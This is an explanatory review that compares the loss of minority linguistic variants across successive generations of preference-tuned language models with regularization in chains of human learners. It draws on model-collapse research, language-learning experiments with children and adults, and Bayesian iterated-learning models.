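# Do successive generations of preference-tuned language models erase minority variants as chains of human learners do?

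## The question and the terms it needs

Languages often have more than one form for the same meaning. English has both "sofa" and "couch", and an invented language in a laboratory can have two plural markers. Each form is a variant, and the one a learner encounters less often is the minority variant. People who learn from inconsistent input often produce less variation than the input contained, which linguists call regularization. In iterated learning, each learner learns from the output of an earlier learner who learned in the same way. Over a chain of such learners, the minority variant can disappear.

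Language models are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. They now learn partly from text that earlier models wrote, and their developers tune them towards the answers people prefer. Do minority variants disappear over successive models as they do in chains of human learners, and for the same reasons?

The comparison is recent. In July 2024, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) published *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* in *Nature*. They reported that models which learn indiscriminately from model-written text first lose the rare content of the original data and later lose much of its variety, a process they called model collapse. Eight weeks later, *Nature* printed a one-page letter by Smith, Kirby, Guo and Griffiths (2024), who research iterated learning at the University of Edinburgh and Princeton University. The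 letter's title is its thesis: *AI model collapse might be prevented by studying human language transmission*.

According to Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, the letter argues that passing a language through learners pushes it towards simplicity, that using it to communicate pushes it to stay expressive, and that the tension between the two explains why models degrade when they train on their own output. They credit the letter to Shumailov, apparently confusing it with the July paper. Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, were among those who had already begun to apply iterated learning to language models.

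Not everyone who accepts the parallel expects damage. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, worry about what collapse would do to smaller language communities, but they also point out that in human chains the same pull towards dominant patterns makes languages regular and easy to learn. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, a mathematical study of very simple neural networks, predicts that a chain of learners can settle on a structured dataset and stay there. It is not yet known whether this carries over to the far more complicated networks behind language models.

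Smith, Perfors and colleagues (2017), in *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation*, describe an experiment in which people learned a miniature language whose plural marker varied unpredictably between *fip* and *tay*. Each participant's descriptions became the next participant's lessons, and nobody in the chain said which marker sounded better. Preference tuning adds such judgments, which further complicates the parallel between language models and human learners.

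The lack of a pattern matters too. In natural languages the choice between variants nearly always depends on context. Glaswegians, for instance, pronounce the last sound of "cat" as a *t* or as a catch in the throat depending on their age, their social class and the formality of the occasion. This is called conditioned variation, and a listener who knows the context can predict the form. A language can keep both forms indefinitely when the choice is conditioned, even if learners resist a choice that looks random.

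### How a language model is made

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of a whole reply *y* to a prompt *x*:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

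The model's output distribution for that prompt is the full set of these probabilities, one for each possible reply. A single reply tells researchers very little about the distribution, so they repeat the prompt many times and count how often each reply appears. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models 96 one-word questions, eight times each. When asked to pick any word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

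Developers shape the output distribution in stages. The Olmo 3 family is a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI has published the data and intermediate models for every stage (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025).

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. It adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to give a higher probability to the token that came next in a document. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and other sources, and then on a further 100 billion tokens that its developers selected to improve its mathematics, code and general knowledge. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the base model Llama 3.1 405B was given the start of a sentence about the US president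 in 2006. It named George W. Bush and then continued with fragments about gambling law and plant breeding. Tülu 3 405B, which adds further training to that base, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

The further training is called post-training, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to predict good replies to prompts token by token, much as in pretraining. People wrote most of these replies in the early recipes, but other models now write most of them. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, count about 2.3 million examples for the "Think" version of Olmo 3, which reasons in writing before it answers. Two other models produced the reasoning in all of these examples.

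In preference tuning, a judge, which may be a person or another model, compares two replies to the same prompt and picks one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses many such choices to train a reward model to score replies, then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective by adjusting the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. Both methods start from a reference model, normally the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. A KL penalty keeps the tuned model close to the reference model by growing as their output distributions move apart. The strength of this penalty is called beta.

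Lambert explains that supervised fine-tuning gives the model a particular reply to imitate, while RLHF conveys which of several replies is better and which kinds to avoid. A minority variant becomes rarer under imitation if it is scarce in the examples, but preference tuning can make it rarer even when it is plentiful, because it repeatedly ranks below another variant.

Many training recipes end with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. A program checks the model's solution to a mathematics problem or runs the code it wrote, and training makes successful replies more probable. Olmo 3 used roughly 105,000 prompts and no KL penalty at this stage. The program scores only correctness, so two correct phrasings earn the same reward.

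Actual pipelines are more complicated than this. Lambert reports that by 2026 leading models go through many rounds of post-training, and that several developers now train a set of specialist models and then use them all to train a single student model.

### What counts as a generation

In an experiment with people, a generation is simply a participant, or a group of participants, that learns the language and produces the data for the next generation to learn from. With models, the term covers quite different arrangements.

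In a chain through data, each model learns from text that the previous model wrote. Guo and colleagues ran such a chain for ten steps. At each step, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, and the experimenters fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on them, so only text passed from one step to the next. The design copies the human experiments, in which every new participant also starts fresh. The 50,000 passages are the transmission bottleneck, the limited amount of data that reaches the next learner. The experimenters estimate that this bottleneck is about a thousand times wider than in typical experiments with people.

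In a chain through weights, each round of training starts from the weights that the previous round produced. The stages of post-training form such a chain, since preference tuning starts from the fine-tuned model and reinforcement learning from the preference-tuned one. Human transmission has no counterpart, because children are not born with their parents' vocabulary. A chain through weights is more like one person who keeps learning for decades and may drop a word from daily use without forgetting it.

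A series of releases is different again, because version numbers identify products without showing what one passed on to the next. A company may build the new model on the old one's weights, have the old model write exercises for the new one, or start over with a fresh crawl of the web. Even with a fresh crawl, the new model inherits from earlier models through the text they wrote. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that models had generated about 30% of the internet as of 2025. Outsiders can seldom tell which method a company used, because the makers of the most complex models do not publish full details of their training. *The One-Word Census* finds that the answers of some companies' models grow more alike from release to release. This trend among products is not yet evidence of transmission, which would require knowing what the newer model inherited.

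One model can also belong to several chains at once. The "Instruct" version of Olmo 3, which answers without writing out its reasoning, starts from the weights of the Think version after supervised fine-tuning. It then trains on examples generated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, so it also descends from another company's models through data. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a newsletter post on the release, the developers distilled both the Think and the Instruct recipes from other leading models. Distillation means training one model on another's output. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) points out that a model that repeatedly distils itself can improve while narrowing, so better scores don't show that variety has survived.

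### What counts as erased

In the mildest sense, a variant is "erased" when it becomes rarer in a model's output. For example, a form might fall from a fifth of a model's replies to a twentieth. Users then see it less often, and any later model trained on those replies gets fewer examples of it, but a modest number of samples will still include it.

A variant is absent from output when it does not appear in the collected replies, so absence depends on how the replies are collected as well as on the model. Language models give every token some probability, however small, so absence is always relative to the number of samples. Eight samples can easily miss an answer that has a probability of one in ten. Absence also depends on the sampling settings. Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards tokens that were already likely. Nucleus sampling keeps the most likely tokens that together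 reach a threshold and discards the rest. With the threshold at 95%, which Guo and colleagues and Karouzos and colleagues both used, a one-token form with a probability of 3% would never appear beside a competitor with 97%. A different setting would bring the form back without any change to the model.

In the strongest sense, a variant is erased when no prompt or sampling setting can recover it from the model. Karouzos and colleagues found that the Think models had lost much of the base model's variety and that suppressing their written reasoning did not restore it, so the loss is in the weights. Yet the Instruct model, which starts from those same weights, regained a median of 40% of the lost variety after fine-tuning on broader data. Some of that may be the original variety returning, but some may be new variety that the GPT models supplied, which would replace the original variants without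 recovering them.

These senses differ most clearly in a chain through data. Suppose that a form vanishes from the passages in the fourth round of an experiment like that of Guo and colleagues. The chain has lost the form, and the fifth model's fine-tuning data will not contain it. But the fifth model is a fine-tuned copy of the original base model, which learned the form in pretraining, so it may still produce it. A person who had never heard *tay* would have no earlier exposure to draw on.

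### Causes of loss, and an example

Learner bias is a learner's own tendency to reproduce some forms more readily than its input warrants. Drift is random change in a variant's share that occurs because each learner copies from a finite sample. Selection is systematic change in a variant's share that occurs because a judge, a user or a reward favours one form.

All of these can end with one form left, so telling them apart requires looking at how the change unfolds. Drift has no preferred direction and sometimes makes the minority variant more common. It also weakens as the sample grows, whereas a bias or a preference keeps acting however much data there is. Shumailov and colleagues trace model collapse to three kinds of error. One comes from finite samples, and is drift. The other two come from the limits of the network and of the training procedure, and belong with learner bias. Preference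 tuning adds selection, which is not among the three. Selection can also enter when someone chooses which model outputs go into the next training set.

The three can be compared using a small example. Suppose a model can answer a certain prompt with either of two equally correct and clear forms. Before preference tuning, it uses the main form in 80% of its replies and the minority form in 20%, the same shares as in the text it learned from. Judges then compare pairs of replies that differ only in this form, and 60% of the judges prefer the main one.

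The 60% could arise because every judge is nearly indifferent and picks the main form six times in ten, or because four judges in ten grew up with the minority form and always choose it. A reward model that receives only the pooled choices cannot distinguish the two cases. The difference matters to users because in the second case the variation is conditioned on the speaker, and a model that could tell its users apart would be able to serve both groups.

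In this example, the minority form appears in 20% of the training replies and gets 40% of the judges' votes. A model that reproduced its training text would therefore keep the form at 20%, and one that matched the judges' votes would raise it to 40%. A model that always gave the reply most judges prefer would never use it. Which of these a preference-tuned model comes closest to depends on the training objective and the strength of the KL penalty.

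## How children and adults change inconsistent input

Adults who learn a small invented language tend to use its competing forms in about the same proportions as the input. Children of five or six more often settle on one form and use it nearly all the time. Psychologists began to test this in the laboratory after studying a few deaf children whose parents had learned sign language late and used it inconsistently.

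One of these children, whom researchers call Simon, learned American Sign Language only from his parents, who had both started in their late teens. For one group of movement signs, the parents produced the correct form about 65% of the time and Simon 88%, according to Chen and Schuler in *Adults regularize variation when linguistic cues suggest low input reliability*. His accuracy matched that of deaf children of native signers. However, his parents' usual handshape for vehicles was wrong, and Simon used it consistently, as Hudson Kam and Newport (2009) point out in *Getting it right by getting it wrong*. He therefore seems to have made a rule of whatever his parents did most often, rather than learning the correct forms from somebody else.

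### Matching the input or settling on one form

To control what learners heard, Hudson Kam and Newport (2005), in *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation*, taught 40 adults a language of 51 words. Over six sessions, each under half an hour, the adults watched filmed scenes and heard a sentence describing each one. A determiner, a short word comparable to "the", followed 45%, 60%, 75% or 100% of the nouns, depending on the group. In the groups below 100%, nothing in the context predicted which nouns would have one. The adults then saw new scenes, heard the verb for each and completed the sentence.

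On average, every group used determiners about as often as they appeared in the input. Of the 27 adults who heard inconsistent input and took this test, 23 used determiners inconsistently, as in their input, one always used them, and three never did.

Psychologists call this probability matching. The term comes from older experiments in which people guessed which of two lights would flash next. When one light flashes at random 70% of the time, adults tend to guess it about 70% of the time. Matching makes them right on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of trials, while the best strategy, always guessing the more common light, would make them right on 70%.

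To test children, Hudson Kam and Newport cut the language to 17 words and acted out the sentences with toys. Seven children, aged about six, heard the determiner after 60% of nouns. One then always used it, four never did and two varied. This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because two of the four adults who had the same lessons also dropped the determiner altogether, and the children differed significantly only from the adults in the first experiment. The experimenter had also taught the nouns on their own, without determiners. If those lessons count, only 35% of the nouns had a determiner, so the children who left it out may have been following the more common pattern.

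The 2009 experiments kept the main determiner at 60% and varied the other 40% of cases. One group of adults heard no determiner in those cases, and four other groups heard 2, 4, 8 or 16 rival determiners in equal shares. Adults used the main determiner more often as the number of rivals grew, reaching almost 90% with 16 rivals. Rarity alone does not explain this, because another 11 adults made few errors with 16 determiners that were just as rare. For this group, each rare determiner always went with one particular noun.

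Children made inconsistent input regular much more readily than adults did. Of 15 children who heard two or four rivals, 14 followed a consistent pattern, while none of the eight adults in the same conditions did. The children's patterns varied. Seven always used the main determiner, four never used a determiner, one always used a rival, and two followed rules of their own, such as marking objects but not subjects. The 2009 paper also reports on children who heard no rivals, but their counts are identical to those from 2005, so they are probably the same children and not a replication.

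A missing determiner is hard to score, because a child who leaves it out may have formed a rule or not learned the word. Austin, Schuler and colleagues (2022), in *Learning a Language from Inconsistent Input*, avoided this problem by putting a determiner after every noun. They also reduced the vocabulary and taught it through games with puppets. In their first two languages, the determiner was either *ka* or *po*. The third language used the main determiner 40% of the time, a second 20% of the time and ten others 4% of the time each. The table shows how often each age group used the main determiner.

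| Main determiner in the input | Children aged 5–6 | Children aged 7–8 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 86% | not tested | 67% |
| 60% | 73% | 60% | 63% |
| 40% | 81% | 49% | 45% |

The young children heard one determiner 40% of the time and used it 81% of the time when each competitor was rarer. In the 60:40 language, where the 40% determiner was the minority variant, they used it only about 27% of the time. They apparently respond to how a form ranks against its competitors rather than how often they hear it.

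Austin and colleagues also taught 13 children a version of the 67:33 language in which each noun always took the same determiner. These children used the main determiner 67% of the time, matching their input. By the last day they chose correctly for 86% of the nouns that took the main determiner and 81% of those that took the rarer one. Children of this age can therefore learn a minority variant when the noun predicts it.

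The seven- and eight-year-olds behaved much more like adults. But each group had only 8 to 16 people, so these experiments show only roughly when the change happens.

### How to measure lost variation

A group average can hide regularization. If six people in ten always use a form and four never do, the group uses it 60% of the time, just as it would if all ten matched a 60% input. This is why Hudson Kam and Newport found no significant difference between children and adults in average determiner use, and saw one only when they looked at individuals. They counted a person as systematic if all, or all but one, of their phrases fitted a single pattern. This criterion excludes anyone who moved only part of the way towards a rule.

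Entropy captures partial change as well. If a speaker uses variant *i* with probability pᵢ, the entropy of that speaker's choices is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

measured in bits. With two variants, entropy is 1 bit when they are equally common and 0 when only one remains. A split of 80:20 has 0.72 bits and a split of 90:10 has 0.47. The 67:33 input of Austin and colleagues had about 0.9 bits. On the last day of testing, adults who had heard the unpredictable version produced about 0.8 bits on average and children about 0.3.

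Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith (2017), in *The cognitive roots of regularization in language*, define regularization as any reduction in entropy, including entropy that takes context into account. This conditional entropy is the average uncertainty about the variant once the context is known:

H(V | C) = −Σ p(c) Σ p(v | c) log₂ p(v | c)

Here *v* is a variant and *c* is a context, such as the noun. In the language where each noun always took the same determiner, *ka* and *po* were as common overall as in the unpredictable language, but the conditional entropy was zero. A learner who hears random variation but uses one variant with some nouns and the other with the rest has regularized the language, yet both variants survive. Regularization and the loss of a minority variant are therefore separate outcomes, though one often leads to the other.

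### Why learners regularize

The main candidate explanations are the burden on memory, something particular to language, difficulty in retrieving forms while speaking, and an expectation that languages are regular. Ferdinand and colleagues tested the first two together on 512 adults. Some participants saw marbles of two colours drawn from a container, while others saw an object named with two invented words. After ten draws or namings, split between the two colours or words in a ratio from 5:5 to 10:0, they produced ten of their own. Half of the conditions used one container or object, and the other half used six in mixed order, so participants had to track six ratios.

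People who followed one container lost no measurable variation. They lost 26% of it with six containers, 28% with one object, and 53% with six objects. The effects of memory load and language were additive, which suggests that they contribute separately. Some of the tendency to regularize is therefore not specific to language.

In the six-object condition, participants made 241 of the 384 ratios more regular, but in 63 of those they did so by favouring the minority word. The average share of the majority word hardly changed, so it would not have revealed this regularisation. Participants were somewhat more likely to favour a minority word that had appeared early in the sequence. A learner's bias towards regularity can therefore eliminate the majority variant too, although less often.

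Some of the loss could be drift within a single learner, so Ferdinand and colleagues simulated random copying of the ratios and counted people as regularizers only if their output was more regular than random copying would plausibly produce. In the six-object condition, 42 of 64 people qualified, compared with 30 of 64 in the six-container condition.

At the end, participants used a slider to estimate the ratios they had seen. Following six items made these estimates less accurate, but the estimates did not lean towards regularity in any condition. Participants' productions were more regular than their estimates, so the loss of variation must have occurred mostly when they were choosing what to produce, not when they were taking in the frequencies.

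This fits Hudson Kam and Newport's explanation that children may have more trouble than adults retrieving forms that are rare or inconsistently used. It may also explain why experiments on memory load disagree. Ferdinand and colleagues cite Perfors (2012), who made the learning stage harder for adults in seven ways and found no effect on regularization. If the difficulty is in retrieval, a heavier load during learning might not matter much. Austin and colleagues raise a related possibility, that young children know both forms but cannot hold back the dominant one. None of these experiments distinguishes this from a failure of retrieval.

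Learners' expectations also affect how much they regularize. Chen and Schuler taught 134 adults a written language in which one plural marker appeared 60% of the time and four others 10% each. They told some participants that an experimenter had written the sentences, and others that an earlier participant had written them under time pressure and might have made mistakes. For some in each group, the rarer markers looked like typing errors, such as *kka* or *ja* for *ka*. Participants regularized more only when they had both been told of possible mistakes and seen markers that looked like typing errors.

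Memory load cannot easily explain that result, since people who saw the same error-like markers without the story did not regularize more. Participants who got the story seem to have discounted forms they took to be errors. In a second experiment, which used speech, markers that resembled mispronunciations increased regularization regardless of what participants heard about the speaker. The reason for this increase is less certain, because markers that sound alike may also be harder to tell apart or remember.

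Both experiments tested adults, so it is still unknown whether young children reason this way. Simon's parents signed less fluently than native signers, so he may have had some reason to treat their rarer forms as mistakes. Some linguists go further and argue that children are born expecting languages to follow firm rules. Austin and colleagues do not share that view but accept that their results are compatible with it. They also mention Perfors's suggestion that limited memory produces regularization only in learners who already lean towards regular patterns. That seems plausible insofar as forgetting a form does not itself determine what the learner will use instead.

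### What children know but do not say

A child who never says a minority variant may still know it. In *When regularization gets it wrong*, Schwab, Lew-Williams and Goldberg (2018) taught six-year-olds and adults two classifiers, *po* and *dax*, which are small words that accompany certain kinds of noun. One went mostly with male puppets and the other mostly with female puppets, and participants heard one twice as often as the other. Adults learned the link with gender and applied it to new puppets. Children missed the link and overused one classifier, even though the experimenter had them practise saying both just before the test.

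A second group of six-year-olds had the same lessons but were tested only by choosing between two options. They chose the two classifiers equally often and were more accurate on puppets they already knew. Schwab and colleagues conclude that children simplify in production because they have trouble retrieving forms from a system they have only partly learned. On this account, the children had kept both forms and some knowledge of where each belonged, but had not yet learned the general rule about gender. Because the two groups were made up of different children, comparing them cannot show that any one child knew a form and failed to say it.

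Results from rating tasks are less consistent. In the 60:40 language of Austin and colleagues, young children rated sentences with the minority determiner almost as highly as those with the main one, and well above sentences with a determiner they had never heard. In the language with twelve determiners, the eight young children who gave ratings rated the 20% determiner much lower, no higher than an unfamiliar one. In 2005, Hudson Kam and Newport found that children who heard determiners 60% of the time rated sentences with a missing determiner no better than sentences with a misplaced one, although they had often heard determiners left out and had never heard them misplaced. Young children also find rating tasks difficult, which makes these results hard to interpret.

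The most likely interpretation is that children often keep some knowledge of a variant they have stopped producing. In the terms used earlier for models, the variant is absent from the child's output but not lost. But the next learner in a chain hears only what the child says.

### Variation that children do learn

Children outside the laboratory reproduce a good deal of variation. Chen and Schuler describe a seven-year-old, David, whom the linguist William Labov studied in 1989. Like many English speakers, David sometimes dropped the final consonant of words such as "west" and "sand". He and his parents both dropped it more often in casual conversation, and more often before certain consonants than before a vowel. These contexts made dropping the consonant more likely but not certain, and David learned the probabilities.

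Samara and colleagues (2017), as summarized by Austin and colleagues, taught children an invented language in which the choice of determiner depended on who was speaking. The children learned the pattern when each speaker always used the same determiner. When each speaker only preferred one, the children made the language more regular, but much less so than when the choice did not depend on the speaker. Hudson Kam (2015) found a similar result with a determiner that was common on subjects and rare on objects.

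A context that predicts the variant therefore protects it to some degree, but other factors matter too. Chen and Schuler also cite a 2018 study by Hendricks, Miller and Jackson in which children learned variation that no context predicted. The amount of input may partly explain this. Participants in these experiments had a few hours of exposure at most, and the children in Samara's study regularized less as they heard more of the language.

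More input can also correct a child's regularization. English-speaking children commonly say "goed" for a time and then stop, because the people around them keep saying "went". Hudson Kam and Newport argue that children who regularize random variation get no such correction, because speakers do not use the dropped form consistently in any context.

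## How variants disappear along a chain of human learners

A form that one learner in a chain fails to produce is lost to all later learners, even if no learner is biased against it. Mathematical models show how much loss chance alone would cause and how much learners' expectations change that amount.

### Copying without a bias

Suppose a learner hears N examples of a form with two variants. The learner produces N new examples, choosing each variant with a probability equal to its share of the input, and the next learner hears those and does the same. Geneticists call this the Wright-Fisher model, and *Classifying evolutionary forces in language change using neural networks* applies it to competing cultural variants when nobody prefers one over another.

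If N = 10 and a minority variant has a share of 20%, each new example has an 80% chance of using the other variant. The probability that the minority variant is missing from all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A learner who only copies never produces a form absent from the input, so the loss is permanent.

If many chains begin with the minority variant at 20%, this kind of copying keeps its average share at 20%, because gains in some chains balance losses in others. But each chain eventually settles on a single variant, so the minority variant takes over in 20% of the chains and disappears from the other 80%.

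A convenient measure of the remaining diversity is 2pq, where p and q are the shares of the two variants. It is the probability that two examples picked at random use different variants. The share that the next learner produces, p′, has an average of p and a variance of pq/N, from which it follows that

E[2p′(1 − p′)] = 2pq (1 − 1/N)

With N = 10, expected diversity shrinks by a tenth each generation, from 0.32 to about 0.11 after ten generations. With N = 100, it would still be 0.29 after ten generations, and the 20% variant would have about two chances in ten billion of vanishing in a single generation.

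Real speakers learn from several people and from samples of unequal size. But according to *How individuals change language*, many copying models that look different produce the same patterns of who inherited a form from whom. The simple model's results are therefore fairly general.

### Learners with expectations

Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, replaced the copier with a Bayesian learner, who combines the examples with prior expectations. This learner tries to estimate θ, the probability with which the language uses a particular variant. Before any examples arrive, the learner finds some values of θ more plausible than others. A Beta distribution with parameter *a* describes these expectations:

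p(θ) ∝ θ^(a−1) (1 − θ)^(a−1)

When *a* is 1, every value is equally plausible. When *a* is below 1, the curve is U-shaped, which means the learner expects one variant to dominate but does not know which. When *a* is above 1, the curve is bell-shaped, which means the learner expects the variants to be about equally common.

The learner then hears N examples, of which x use the variant. For a given θ, the probability of this input is proportional to θˣ(1 − θ)^(N−x). Bayes' rule multiplies it by the prior to give the posterior, which describes what the learner believes after hearing the examples:

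p(θ | x) ∝ θ^(x+a−1) (1 − θ)^(N−x+a−1)

This is another Beta distribution, with an average of (x + a)/(N + 2a). The prior has the same effect as hearing each variant *a* more times. For a learner who heard the variant in two of ten examples, the average is 0.21 if *a* is 0.1, 0.25 if it is 1 and 0.35 if it is 5. These averages move closer together as N grows, which makes it hard to infer a person's expectations from their output alone.

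Finally, the learner chooses a value of θ and produces N examples for the next person. Learners who draw the value at random from their posterior are called samplers. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) proved in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* that a chain of samplers converges on the prior.

The heart of the proof is short. Suppose the speakers of one generation hold each possible language h with its prior probability P(h). The data d that they produce then have the probability P(d) = Σ P(d | h) P(h), summed over all languages. A sampler who hears d adopts h with probability P(d | h) P(h) / P(d). Averaging over everything the sampler might hear gives

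Σ P(d) · P(d | h) P(h) / P(d) = P(h) Σ P(d | h) = P(h)

because the probabilities of all possible data add up to 1. A chain that has reached the prior therefore stays there. It will also get there from any starting point, as long as learners have some chance of moving from any language to any other and do not simply alternate between them. The exception is a case such as two languages that share no utterances and that speakers reproduce without error, where everyone keeps the language of the first speaker.

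The amount of data affects how fast the chain converges but not the distribution it converges to. Even after converging, an individual chain keeps moving between languages, spending time on each in proportion to its prior probability. Griffiths and Kalish add that the prior need not be innate or specific to language. It includes anything that makes one hypothesis easier to adopt than another, such as limited memory or experience in other areas.

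The table applies these results to two variants and ten examples per generation. It shows how often a sampler would use a variant that was absent from the input, and the average diversity, 2θ(1 − θ), that a long chain would reach.

| Prior parameter *a* | Learner's expectation | Chance of using an absent variant | Long-run diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | One variant dominates | 7% | 0.08 |
| 1 | None | 48% | 0.33 |
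| 5 | Roughly equal shares | 90% | 0.45 |

Under the U-shaped prior, variants drop out by chance and the learner seldom brings them back. The prior does not reduce the minority variant's average use. After hearing it 20% of the time, a learner with *a* = 0.1 uses it 20.6% of the time on average. Samplers lose variants by chance more often than copiers do, because both their choice of θ and their production of examples are random. A sampler with *a* = 0.1 omits the 20% variant from all ten examples about 20% of the time, compared with 11% for the copier.

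### Learners who choose the most probable language

Other learners might adopt the language with the highest posterior probability. This maximizes the chance of choosing the language the teacher speaks, but it changes what happens along the chain.

Griffiths and Kalish give an example with two languages, in which each learner hears one utterance. Suppose the languages agree on half of the things speakers talk about, speakers make errors 5% of the time, and learners give one language a prior probability of 60%. In the long run, a chain of samplers would speak that language 60% of the time. By their formula, a chain of maximizers would speak it about 95% of the time, and the same is true for any prior between 50% and 95%. This is because every maximizer chooses the favoured language whenever the utterance fits both, however slight the preference.

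Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths (2006), in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, show how this exaggeration depends on the transmission bottleneck. In their model, a language assigns each of four meanings to one of four classes, which can be thought of as endings. The prior slightly favours languages that reuse an ending. A completely regular language, which uses one ending throughout, is 1.7 times as probable as a language with four different endings, and the four completely regular languages together have a prior probability of only 2.3%. Those four languages make up 58% of the long-run distribution when maximizers learn from ten examples, and 84% when they learn from three.

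A narrow bottleneck favours rules because a rule can survive on very little evidence. Kirby (2017) explains in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* that learners can extend a general pattern to cases they have not heard, but an idiosyncratic form survives only if each new learner encounters it. Dowman and colleagues also ran simulations in which some meanings came up more often than others, and the common meanings were more likely to keep irregular forms. This fits English, where the ten most common verbs all have irregular past tenses.

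Languages may therefore be much more regular than their speakers' expectations. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* even suggests that the strength of a bias may be unrelated to how consistently the world's languages reflect it.

Some learners fall in between, sharpening the posterior by raising it to a power before drawing from it. Reali and Griffiths credit this idea to a 2007 journal paper by Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths, and suggest it might describe people better than pure maximizing does.

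### How learning can be equivalent to genetic drift

When the task is to estimate a share, Reali and Griffiths treat the maximizer as a learner who always uses the posterior average, (x + a)/(N + 2a). They proved that a chain of such learners is equivalent to the Wright-Fisher model with mutation, and published the result in *Words as alleles* (2010). Rewriting the average shows why:

(x + a)/(N + 2a) = (1 − u) · x/N + u · ½, where u = 2a/(N + 2a)

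This learner behaves like someone who copies a randomly chosen example with probability 1 − u and otherwise picks one of the two variants by tossing a coin. The coin toss acts as mutation because it can bring back a variant that the chain has lost. With ten examples, u is 17% if *a* is 1 and 2% if *a* is 0.1. As *a* approaches zero, so does u, leaving only copying.

The copier from the beginning of this section is therefore the limiting case of a Bayesian learner who firmly expects one variant to dominate. This makes drift harder to distinguish from learner bias, because the same chain can be described as unbiased copying or as learning with an extreme prior. Sample size can still distinguish drift from a bias that lowers a form's average share, since only drift fades as each learner sees more examples.

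In this setting, maximizing slows the loss of variants. A learner with *a* = 0.1 who uses the posterior average omits the 20% variant about 10% of the time, half as often as a sampler with the same prior. Maximizers exaggerate a preference for one whole language over another, but a U-shaped prior over shares favours neither variant.

*Words as alleles* uses the equivalence to work out how language would change if speakers had no preference between forms. Drift alone can reproduce the S-shaped curve that new forms often follow as they replace old ones, the distribution of word frequencies, and the relationship between a word's frequency and its chance of dying out. An S-shaped curve is therefore not enough to show that speakers preferred the new form.

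### A chain of people naming objects

Reali and Griffiths taught 30 students names for six moving objects. Each object had two invented names, which appeared ten times in total, in a ratio from 0:10 to 5:5. The students then chose between the two names ten times for each object. A name that had appeared 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 times was chosen 0.3, 0.9, 1.6, 3.6, 4.7 or 5 times on average. Only six of the 30 students used a single name for every object, and most seemed to be matching the frequencies they had seen.

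The experimenters then arranged 50 other students in ten chains of five and used each student's answers to teach the next. By the fourth learner, every object in every chain had only one name. The samplers' model fitted these data best with *a* = 0.026, a strongly U-shaped prior. It gave an average probability of 0.41 to the count that each learner produced, compared with 0.30 for the maximizers' model.

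A third experiment suggests that the method itself does not force every chain towards one form. Another 50 people, again in ten chains, watched ten coin flips and predicted ten more. The experimenter secretly switched coins so that the first person in each chain saw a 9:1 split. Nine of the ten chains moved back towards equal numbers of heads and tails, and the best-fitting value of *a* was 4.38. The tenth went the other way after its first participant saw nine tails and predicted ten. Both experiments were subject to drift and passed on ten examples at a time, so the difference in results must come mainly from what people expect of coins and of words.

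Reali and Griffiths conclude that a weak bias, hard to see in one learner, can have strong effects over a chain, but judging by their own model, the bias seems not to have been so weak. With *a* close to zero, expected diversity in a chain of samplers is multiplied by (N − 1)/(N + 1) in each generation, which is 0.82 for ten examples. About 45% of the original diversity should have remained after four learners, but the students had none left. No sampler with a symmetrical Beta prior would be expected to lose it that fast. The students probably favoured one word for each object more actively than this model allows.

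Group averages may have hidden part of the bias, because individual learners in a very similar six-object task by Ferdinand and colleagues removed about half of the variation.

### How both plural markers survived

The language in a chain can also become regular without losing either variant. *Eliminating unpredictable variation through iterated learning* (Smith and Wonnacott, 2010) describes a chain experiment with two plural markers, *fip* and *tay*. Fifty students formed ten chains of five, and another 15 learned the original language on their own. The original language had four nouns (cow, pig, giraffe and rabbit) and one verb. One marker accompanied 75% of each noun's plurals, and the other accompanied 25%.

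Learners reproduced these shares fairly well on average, but the chains diverged. By the end, the marker that started in the majority made up anywhere from none to all of a chain's plurals. The choice of marker also became predictable from the noun. For example, one chain might use *fip* for cows and pigs and *tay* for rabbits and giraffes.

Some association between nouns and markers will arise by chance, so Smith and Wonnacott compared each person's language with 100,000 random reassignments of the same markers. Only three of the ten people who began the chains produced a language significantly more predictable than chance. After five learners, seven chains still had both markers, and in six of those the language was significantly more predictable than chance. Nine of the ten final languages had no unpredictable variation, and six of those nine kept both markers.

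The bottleneck in this experiment was 16 plural sentences, which the experimenters repeated three times to make the next person's lessons. In a second experiment, 40 people in eight chains produced three times as many sentences, with no repetition. The results were the same, so the outcome does not depend on the narrower bottleneck.

Smith and Wonnacott attribute the difference from Reali and Griffiths's study to context. In the earlier study, each pair of words belonged to a single object, so nothing could determine which word to use. Smith and Wonnacott's learners could use different markers with different nouns, though each noun still ended up with only one marker. If this had happened independently for each of the four nouns, with a 75% chance of ending up with the majority marker, both markers would have survived in about 68% of chains, close to the seven in ten observed. A minority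 variant may thus survive because there are several nouns it could end up with, and its chance of surviving would probably be higher with 40 nouns than with four.

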